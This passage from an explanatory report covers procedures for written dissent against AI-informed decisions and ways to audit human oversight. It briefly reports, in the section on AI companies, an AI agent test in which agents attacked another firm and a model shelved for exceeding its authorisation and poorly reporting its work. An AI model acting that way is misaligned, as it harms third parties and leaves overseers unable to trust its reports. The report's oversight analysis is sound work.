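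Once the decision-maker has answered every point, he records one overall decision, signs it and sends it to everyone who received the memo. The dissenter then marks whether each reply deals with her point. She can mark a reply as adequate and still disagree with it.

### Deadlines, appeals and the review date

No experiment supports particular deadlines. These fit the four-week schedule suggested earlier, in which the memo arrives at the end of the second week:

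- The decision owner has five working days to answer a full memo, or two for a short note.
- The dissenter has two working days to appeal.
- Whoever hears the appeal has three working days to settle it.

If the decision owner misses the deadline for answering the dissent, the decision waits. Otherwise he could avoid answering by letting the deadline pass. In an emergency he can act first and reply within a week, as long as he writes down why he couldn't wait and avoids irreversible steps where he can.

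Public agencies can take far longer. An older directive from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed 120 days to settle a formal disagreement, with extensions for complex cases, though the agency has since revised the directive and may have changed the limit. That may suit a lasting safety policy, but few business decisions can wait four months. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, recommends that the NRC hear differing views without letting them take up a disproportionate share of its resources.

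Appeals need narrow grounds, because a dissenter who could appeal against every rejection would almost have a veto. She should be able to appeal if the decision owner left a point unanswered, if his reply depends on a fact she can show is wrong, or if he had a personal stake he didn't disclose. The appeal goes one level up. At the ambulance service, the chair of the board would hear an appeal against the chief executive's reply, and could order a proper answer, allow more time or take over the decision.

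The record also needs a review date. The review should happen on that date or when a signpost appears, whichever comes first, because the date may come too late and the signpost may go unnoticed if nobody is counting. If the nurse line passes its trial, the director could review it after each of the first four quarters, or as soon as the signpost appears. The nurse who checks the hospital records should report the count to both the director and the dissenter.

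If the plan changes, the signpost may need to change too. The dissenter proposed a signpost of three extra misses in a quarter when the software was going to take 10,000 calls a quarter. If it takes only the 7,000 daytime calls and the true rate of extra misses is 0.03%, three or more would appear in 35% of quarters, down from 58%. Lowering the threshold to two would raise that to 62%, but it would also cause a false alarm in 16% of quarters if the true rate was 0.01%.

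### How three public bodies handle objections

Several public bodies already run formal procedures for disagreement. These procedures show what happens when an organisation has to answer objections for years, although none was designed for AI advice.

NASA (2013) traces the protection of dissenting opinions partly to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In *Dissenting Opinions*, a safety presentation, NASA admits that before some of its mishaps and tragedies, decision-makers never heard technically sound objections that people had. Staff now use a procedure called Formal Dissent, which NASA (2023) defines as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review quickly. Engineering, safety and health officials known as technical authorities steer the case, which can go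 as high as the Administrator, the head of NASA.

NASA therefore lets people appeal on the merits, a wider ground than the three suggested above. An organisation might want to do the same for decisions that could kill someone. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older guide, also describes a memo that a representative of each view approves before it goes to the next level. A dissenter and a decision owner could use the same kind of memo for appeals, so that neither can misrepresent the other's position. NASA doesn't seem to publish how often people use the procedure or how the cases end.

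The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for dissent on drafts and on settled positions. NRC staff can file a non-concurrence against a draft while colleagues are still reviewing it. Once the agency has taken a position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion against it. The inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* found the draft-stage procedure valuable and generally working as intended, with room for improvement.

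According to the NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. One person withdrew theirs, and the agency had issued decisions on 24. Those figures don't show how many of the 24 opinions changed anything. In a staff survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. The agency found that encouraging because so few employees had any experience with the procedure, but the unwilling 15% could include people with something important to report.

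In the UK, the permanent secretary who runs a government department is also its accounting officer, answerable to Parliament for its spending. If a minister's spending decision fails the Treasury's tests of regularity, propriety, value for money or feasibility, the accounting officer has a duty to ask for a written direction, according to the Institute for Government, a think-tank. The official then carries out the decision, but the minister bears responsibility for it. The government's page on *Ministerial Directions* states that the presumption since 2011 has been to publish these directions unless they need to stay confidential. If a direction is kept confidential, the chairs of two parliamentary committees see both the request and the direction, according to a Treasury answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament.

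The Institute for Government counted 55 directions from 1990 to 2015, only five of them after the 2010 election. In a later answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the Treasury counted 41 published since April 2011. Permanent secretaries or their stand-ins had requested 38 of them. Most of the 41 must have come after the Institute's count, which could mean that officials objected more often or that ministers became more willing to overrule them.

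The count can't show how often objections work. A minister issues a direction only when going ahead despite an objection, so if an official talks a minister out of a bad plan, there is no direction to count. An organisation that logged only rejected objections would have the same problem, so it should also record memos that changed the decision and recommendations that their authors withdrew after reading a memo.

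| | NASA Formal Dissent | NRC differing professional opinion | UK ministerial direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may or must object | Anyone with a serious disagreement may; the older guide calls speaking up a responsibility | Any employee or contractor may | The accounting officer must, if the plan fails a test |
| Who must answer | The next level of management, up to the Administrator | Management, with some appeals going to the Commission | The minister |
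| What is in writing | A memo with each side's view | The opinion, and a decision with its rationale | The official's request and the minister's direction |
| Who sees it | The management chain | The person who filed it learns the decision and the rationale | The public, or two committee chairs if confidential |

Only the UK procedure requires dissent, and only when the official finds that a plan falls short. NASA and the NRC protect authentic dissent. In all three, an official who sees nothing wrong with a plan doesn't have to write a case against it. A dissent obligation goes further because it makes somebody look for problems even when everyone is content, but it also produces some objections that nobody believes.

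The minister's signature is the feature most worth copying. A decision owner who has to sign a sentence such as "I have read point 3 and am going ahead without the longer trial" can't later say that nobody told him. Northern Ireland has its own version of the procedure. Its Department of Finance has an "acid test" that is useful for someone about to sign, which is whether the accounting officer could justify the activity if asked to defend it.

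### Challenge inside AI companies

AI companies have had to design procedures for disagreement in a hurry, and at least one of these procedures comes close to requiring dissent. However, the companies' decisions about AI, such as whether to release a model, aren't always informed by AI.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that it should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which its most advanced models learn from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that summarises the post, the steps are:

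1. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes an objection report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

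On Bu's account, this is a true dissent duty because somebody has to write the objections, whether or not they have doubts, and somebody has to answer them. The vetoes also make it stronger than the obligation described here. But the training team answers the objections instead of the leaders who decide, and Bu doesn't mention a search for missing perspectives. Yang Liang's shorter account, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), includes the vetoes but not the objection report. Both report that OpenAI has begun applying the guidelines and expects to revise them.

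Under OpenAI's rules for releasing models, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's dangers and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. It can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The company documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

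Members of the group may well object to a release, but none of them has to write the case against it, and leadership doesn't have to answer their objections point by point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these arrangements may change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, 2026, still describes a review in which a model needs a safety assessment before it can advance to the next stage.

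Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, relies on Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which the company reviews before it releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Both processes review an argument made by the company itself. They include a duty to dissent only if a named person must write the opposing case and someone must answer it.

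Outsiders see very little of what happens when someone inside these companies objects. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has collected much of what is public, including court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* covers OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on a model called Astra, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* covers OpenAI's decision in September to shelve a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

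| Decision at OpenAI | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Two delayed models | Kolter testified that the committee formally asked for both delays and met no pushback | When and why the committee asked |
| Not stopping a security test in June 2026 | Staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required"; in July the company's AI agents attacked another firm, Hugging Face | Whether anyone objected to that advice, and whether the committee knew about earlier failures |
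| Slowing Astra in August | The company had found that its hacking abilities might have reached a critical threshold | Who made the decision |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users | Whether anyone objected in writing, to releasing the model or to shelving it |

The decision in June shows most clearly why a record matters. If somebody argued for stopping the test, a record would help the company learn whose judgment to trust next time, and if nobody did, the company could ask why. The outcome with GPT-6.1 Astra looks cautious, but that doesn't prove internal dissent worked. Jain also described a trade-off, since the model was less "lazy" than its predecessors when a task became difficult. A dissenter assigned to that decision would have had to argue for releasing the model.

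Outside evaluators might fill part of the gap. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluation of AI models, and CBS News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Both companies pledged to let such evaluators work inside them. In its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI had written only that it "may" seek input from external experts.

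Like other outsiders, an embedded evaluator has less to fear from the company's managers than an employee does. But evaluation is still only a review unless the company must answer the findings before it acts. The pledges would come closer to a dissent duty if they specified who must reply, by when, and whether the evaluator can publish an objection the company rejects.

### Directors who rely on AI

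When a board makes the decision, a dissent memo can affect the directors' legal position. The rules vary by country and courts have had little chance to apply them to AI, so an organisation should take legal advice.

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. The law was written with people in mind, so a director who relies directly on a chatbot's answer has a much weaker claim to this protection. One who relies on a finance chief's report may be protected even if an AI helped to prepare it. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and to use reasonable care, skill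 and diligence. A director who simply did what an AI recommended would struggle to show that they had met either duty.

A dissent memo can weaken the protection as well as strengthen it. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many US states have adopted in some form, directors can't rely on a report if they know something that makes relying on it unwarranted. If the nurse line's board has read that the pilot covered only weekday calls, it can no longer rely comfortably on "no extra misses" as evidence about Saturday nights. So the board's reply matters legally. If the board keeps nurses on the night calls, or explains why the objection is wrong, it has dealt with what it learned from the memo.

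A director who writes the memo because it is her turn, and then votes for the plan, has not dissented under the Model Act. The Act presumes that a director who attends a meeting has agreed to what the board does there, unless the minutes record her dissent or abstention, or she gives written notice of one at the meeting or immediately afterwards. The minutes should therefore record the memo and the vote separately: "Ms Okafor presented the required case against the plan. She voted in favour." If she really opposes the plan, she should vote against it and make sure that the minutes record her vote.

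### When the memo may end up in court

Managers often fear, reasonably, that a written objection will help someone sue them. In US federal courts, each side can generally demand documents that are relevant to the case, proportionate to its needs and not privileged. If the software misses a heart attack on a Saturday night, the family's lawyer will want the objection that predicted it, and may argue that the service knew about the danger and went ahead anyway.

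Copying a lawyer on a dissent memo won't necessarily keep it private. Legal privilege protects communications made to get or give legal advice, but a dissent memo is a business document that the organisation would have written anyway. A dissenter with a legal question should ask it separately, so that the answer is more likely to stay privileged and everyone else can still read the memo.

Leaving risks out of the papers is not a safe legal strategy, because a missing record can also hurt the organisation. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk and without documents to support the price. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The board's minutes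 showed no regular discussion of food safety. Neither case involved AI or a dissent memo, so they don't prove that a memo would have protected anyone.

The most damaging document is probably a specific warning with no answer, because it proves that the organisation knew about the danger without showing that anyone thought about it. The $50,000 would look terrible to a jury with or without the memo, since it was already in the finance team's spreadsheet. The memo would at least let the service show that somebody questioned the figure and that the director asked how the team had reached it.

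The dissenter should write as though an opposing lawyer will read the page. She can state that the pilot included no night calls and explain what might happen as a result, without calling the plan "reckless" or guessing at her colleagues' motives. The organisation's lawyer may check the wording but shouldn't be able to remove facts. The organisation should keep memos and replies together for a fixed period, and nobody should delete either once a lawsuit looks likely, because courts can punish the destruction of evidence.

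## When dissent becomes a formality, and how to detect it

An organisation can collect signed dissent memos and replies for years without any decision changing. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the recommendations were all sound or people had stopped looking for problems. Few researchers have studied a standing duty to dissent over a long period. Two of the better-documented examples come from police work and military intelligence, where people challenge other people's judgment. The AI examples involve staff who could override a system but had no duty to argue against it.

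### Appointed critics in the Dutch police

Dutch detectives investigating a murder in a park in Schiedam focused on one suspect and ignored evidence that pointed elsewhere, and a court convicted an innocent person. An evaluation of the case recommended independent critics, and in 2006 the Dutch police introduced "critical review" to prevent this kind of tunnel vision.

Salet and Terpstra (2013), in *Tegenspraak bij de politie*, analysed 26 of these reviews and interviewed representatives of the police forces. The reviews had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. Salet and Terpstra still recommended keeping them, even though the work took up scarce police time.

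They also found that reviewers who stay away from the team are more independent but may miss facts that the detectives know, while those who work closely with it learn more but may come to share its theory. A dissenter who spends two weeks with the people who prepared a recommendation may likewise come to share their view.

The study is evidence that appointed critics can change how people handle serious cases, but it can't show that they prevented wrongful convictions. Even if the critics achieved nothing and 1% of major investigations ended in a wrongful conviction, there would be a 77% chance of finding none among 26.

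### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel's military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since it failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria that began the 1973 war. By 2023, the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for a US research institute that draws heavily on press reports.

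In 2023, most Israeli leaders believed that Hamas wanted calm in Gaza. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit says he challenged this view four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on October 7, in notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26 and at two meetings. He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was building ties with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* takes this account from a television report on a letter he wrote in December 2023.

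Hanauer and Connell write that nobody appeared to heed him, and they doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded leaders who were so sure of their view. As far as Hanauer and Connell know, nobody senior asked for a different reading of the intelligence on Gaza until the morning of the attack.

Official inquiries seem to have published no finding about the unit's four warnings. What they have concluded about warnings in general has changed over time:

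- In February 2025, the army's own inquiries found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance. They also found "no systematic effort to challenge" the belief about Hamas, as reported by Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.
- In November 2025, a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman finished reviewing 25 of those inquiries. It concluded that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to the news agency JNS. The army had failed to raise its readiness "despite the warning", the committee wrote in a passage quoted in TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*.
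- On October 4, 2026, the army ended its inquiries. Its chief of staff honoured a warrant officer who had warned that Hamas was ready for a large surprise assault, and condemned "the suppression of critical thinking" (JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) covers the ceremony).

Israel still has no state commission of inquiry. Critics of the government fear that the delay will lead to lost evidence and confused testimony, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*

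The finding that nobody systematically challenged the belief is hard to reconcile with the existence of a unit whose job was to challenge it. Perhaps the investigators thought one civilian and a few reservists didn't amount to a systematic effort.

The case shows that a critic can reach everyone who matters and still change nothing. None of these accounts mentions a duty to answer him in writing. Such a duty might have made somebody explain why he was wrong, or it might have produced four polite rejections that gave no reasons.

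The unit's correct warning in 2023 can't show that it had better judgment than the analysts it opposed. A unit that always argues against the consensus will be right eventually. The warning would be impressive if the unit had predicted a confrontation only once, but would mean little if it had predicted one every autumn for ten years. An auditor would need a list of the unit's earlier warnings, and nobody seems to have published one.

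### Polish advisers who could override on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collected examples of failed human oversight in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one example, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much support they received.

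Advisers were allowed to change a person's category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether they fitted the person. The EDPS concludes that the advisers couldn't meaningfully intervene, whatever their formal role. Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, who studied the same system, has presented evidence that frontline staff over-relied on it, according to a seminar notice from the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

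When a job centre manager has banned overrides, nobody can judge the algorithm from an override rate of zero. The EDPS doesn't report how often the algorithm was wrong, so readers can't tell from this case how many people lost support because advisers stayed silent.

### What 95% agreement can mean

Spain's VioGén system assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS points out that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers were judging for themselves.

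The figure can't settle the matter. In an earlier example, two managers agreed with an AI equally often but made very different decisions, and here the AI's quality is unknown too. If *p* is again the chance that the AI is wrong, and *d* and *f* are the chances that people overturn a wrong and a right recommendation, the override rate is

*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Many combinations of these three numbers produce an override rate of 5%. The table shows three such combinations for 1,000 invented recommendations with two options each. The idle reviewer rejects one recommendation in 20 without reading any of them.

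| | Good AI, careful reviewer | Good AI, idle reviewer | Poor AI, idle reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 45 | 3 | 15 |
| Right ones overridden | 5 | 47 | 35 |
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong decisions left | 20 | 104 | 320 |

The rate at which people agree with an AI is more informative when the AI's accuracy is known, because people can correct its errors only by overriding it. If VioGén were wrong in 20% of cases, officers who overrode it in 5% of cases would have caught at most a quarter of its errors.

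For a system like VioGén, though, accuracy is hard to measure from what happens afterwards. If the police protect a woman the system rated as high risk, and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

Another check, which the EDPS suggests auditors consider, is to have officers record their own assessment before they see the system's. Suppose officers' first assessments match the system's 70% of the time and their final decisions match it 95% of the time. If no officer who agreed with the system at first later disagreed, officers switched to the system's assessment in 25 of every 30 disagreements. They may have been right to switch, but an auditor can now read those cases to find out why they did.

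### Five patterns of decay

A dissent obligation can turn into a formality in several ways, and each leaves traces in the files.

| Pattern | What happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Token objections | The dissenter writes something harmless to complete the file. | With the names removed, a colleague can't tell which decision the memo concerns. |
| A tolerated but ignored critic | Decision owners thank the dissenter and carry on. | Replies reject points without giving a fact or document, and no plan changes all year. |
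| Copied memos | Dissenters reuse an old memo or the AI's own list of risks. | Long passages match, sometimes with details from the wrong case. |
| Punished overrides | Managers make it harder or riskier to reject the AI than to follow it. | Overrides stop after a manager complains about one, or need signatures that acceptances don't. |
| Reflexive objection | The dissenter attacks every recommendation equally hard. | Every memo has the same number of points and expresses the same degree of doubt. |

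Real cases exist for three of these. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system to recover welfare overpayments, managers set targets for the number of debt notices. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without a proper review, which is close to token objection. When the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group with no power to change how the algorithm was applied. As an example of punishment, Hanauer and Connell cite a report that a senior Israeli commander threatened a border sentry with court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense", meaning her warnings about Hamas. The other two, copied memos and reflexive objection, are on the list because they are easy to imagine, and no one has measured them.

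Every sign in the table can have an innocent explanation. Two similar property purchases may deserve similar memos. A year without a changed plan may be luck, because if one memo in five should change something, ten in a row will change nothing 11% of the time. An auditor who finds a sign should therefore read the files and speak to the people involved before calling the duty a formality. The auditor should also ask whether dissenting has harmed anyone's career, which the earlier rules for protecting dissenters cover.

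### A log of dissents and overrides

Most of these signs are visible only if the organisation keeps a log with one entry for every decision that falls under the duty, including those where everyone followed the AI. Each entry needs:

- the recommendation and the version of the system that produced it;
- the views people recorded before they saw it;
- the dissenter's points, and the percentage chance she gives that the recommendation will prove wrong;
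- the reply to each point, and whether the decision owner followed the AI, changed the plan or overrode it;
- the reason for any override, and who gained from it;
- the outcome on the review date, marked "right", "wrong" or "can't tell", and who judged it.

Having dissenters write a percentage makes their dissents comparable. Hanauer and Connell noticed that Israeli sentries and analysts expressed their concerns in very different ways, from bare reports to confident predictions of an invasion, which made individual warnings easy to dismiss as alarmist. US intelligence agencies avoid some of this confusion by tying phrases such as "very likely" to a probability of roughly 80%. The percentages also let the auditor check how well calibrated the dissenters are and identify reflexive objectors, who will write 40% on nearly everything.

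The entry on who gained from an override helps show whether overrides serve only the company. The EDPS describes a study of hiring and lending decisions, with 1,400 professionals, in which participants were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If a lender's staff override the AI often, but only to refuse loans, dissent may look healthy in the log while doing nothing for applicants whom the AI wrongly rejected.

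Someone other than the decision owner should judge the outcomes, preferably without knowing what the dissenter predicted. A high share of "can't tell" verdicts is normal, especially for overturned recommendations. The auditor should report that share rather than drop those cases, because counting only the clear ones could make the duty look much better or worse than it is.

Even a perfect log accumulates evidence slowly. If an organisation makes twelve major decisions a year and its AI is wrong 10% of the time, there is a 28% chance that a whole year contains no wrong recommendations. Collecting 20 of them would take nearly 17 years on average. An auditor who wants an answer sooner has to create wrong recommendations deliberately.

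### Planting flawed recommendations

Security staff who screen bags by X-ray already face tests of this kind. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, then tells the operator whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends such tests because people become less vigilant when errors are rare, though it gives no figures on how well the tests work.

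A board can't simply slip a false recommendation into its agenda. A fake proposal to close Milldale would take up days of a dissenter's time and frighten the staff. It could also go wrong badly if somebody acted on it. It is safer to run the test as an exercise with past or invented decisions:

1. The auditor collects 60 short cases that reviewers haven't seen, each with an AI recommendation and its supporting documents.
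2. She plants one serious flaw in 20 of them. For example, she removes a notice about a closed bridge and changes the forecast to match, or adds a study that doesn't exist. Reviewers must be able to discover the flaw with the records and contacts they would normally have.
3. Two specialists independently confirm that each planted flaw should stop the recommendation, and that the other 40 recommendations are sound.
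4. She mixes the cases and gives them to dissenters and decision owners, who know that it is a test but not how many flaws it contains.
5. She counts a flaw as caught only if the memo identifies it and the decision owner then stops the recommendation. A vague complaint that happens to land on a flawed case doesn't count.
6. Afterwards, she shows everyone what they caught and missed.

She should record separately what the dissenter found and what the decision owner did about it. If dissenters identified 17 of the 20 flaws but decision owners stopped only 12 of those recommendations, more training for dissenters would fix the wrong problem, because decision owners went ahead with five recommendations that dissenters had correctly identified as flawed.

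The auditor should come from outside the group being audited. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of human oversight, and Israel's experience suggests why. When the army's Intelligence Directorate investigated its failures on October 7, it found no negligence. Ynet's *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7*, an opinion article, argues that the investigation showed the same mindset that had caused the failures.

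At the $1,000 per short note assumed earlier, 60 cases would cost $60,000, so a small organisation might spread them over two or three years. In later guidance, the EDPS (2026) advises more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high, and allows lighter methods elsewhere. A test this size makes sense for an organisation that often takes large decisions with AI, but probably not for one that does so twice a year.

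### Reading the results

Suppose that the test produces these results:

| | Stopped | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| Sound recommendations | 6 of 40 | 15% | 6% to 30% |

As with the nurse line's pilot, the interval covers the true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true catch rate were 36%, reviewers would catch 12 or more of the 20 flaws only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 81%, they would catch 12 or fewer about as often.

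Judging reviewers by catch rate alone would reward reflexive objection. Reviewers who stop everything catch all 20 flaws. Reviewers who stop 60% of cases at random catch 12 on average, as this group did, but they also stop 24 of the 40 sound recommendations. The rate of wrongly stopped recommendations is also insufficient on its own, because reviewers who never object get a perfect score of zero.

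The two rates together show that this group can tell flawed recommendations from sound ones. If reviewers had stopped 18 of the 60 cases without regard to the flaws, a result at least this lopsided would happen about once in 1,700 tests, so even a small test can rule out the worst kinds of formality.

It is much less useful for deciding whether the duty to dissent is worthwhile. If 100 of 1,000 real recommendations were wrong, reviewers with these rates would stop 60 wrong ones and 135 right ones, so only 31% of their objections would be justified. That share would be 12% at the unfavourable ends of both intervals and 61% at the favourable ends.

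The earlier formula gives an expected gain of $155,000 for the large decision at the measured rates, but the result ranges from a loss of about $100,000 to a gain of about $340,000 across the intervals for those rates. This range is wider than a 95% interval for the gain, because both rates are unlikely to be at their worst together. An auditor would report that the reviewers notice real flaws and that the duty probably pays for itself, but that the test hasn't proved it does.

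Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases, and even 60 catches out of 100 would leave an interval of about 50% to 70%. Comparing one year with the next is even harder. If the true catch rate stayed at 50%, two tests of 20 flaws each would differ by four or more catches about 27% of the time, so a fall from 12 to 8 is weak evidence that the true rate has dropped.

Individual dissenters' scores are close to meaningless. If six people each face three planted flaws, and all six have a true catch rate of 60%, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them will miss all three. A manager who counted that against someone in an appraisal would be punishing bad luck. The intervals for the group's score also assume that each case is an independent trial, so they are too narrow if one dissenter handled a large share of the flaws.

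Several features of the test could make reviewers look better than they are. A third of the cases contain a flaw, far more than in normal work, and people who know they are taking a test will look harder. Planted flaws may also be more obvious than natural ones. The rate of wrongly stopped recommendations could make reviewers look worse than they are, because a reviewer may find a real problem that both specialists missed. The auditor should examine all six of these recommendations before counting them as mistakes.

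The 60% may also combine very different catch rates for different kinds of flaw. Suppose ten of the planted flaws were invented sources and ten were outdated data, and reviewers caught all ten invented sources but only two cases of outdated data. The intervals, 69% to 100% for invented sources and 3% to 56% for outdated data, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The organisation now knows that its dissenters check references but rarely ask what has changed since the last record. The eight missed cases would make good training material, since the EDPS cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced people's bias toward following it.
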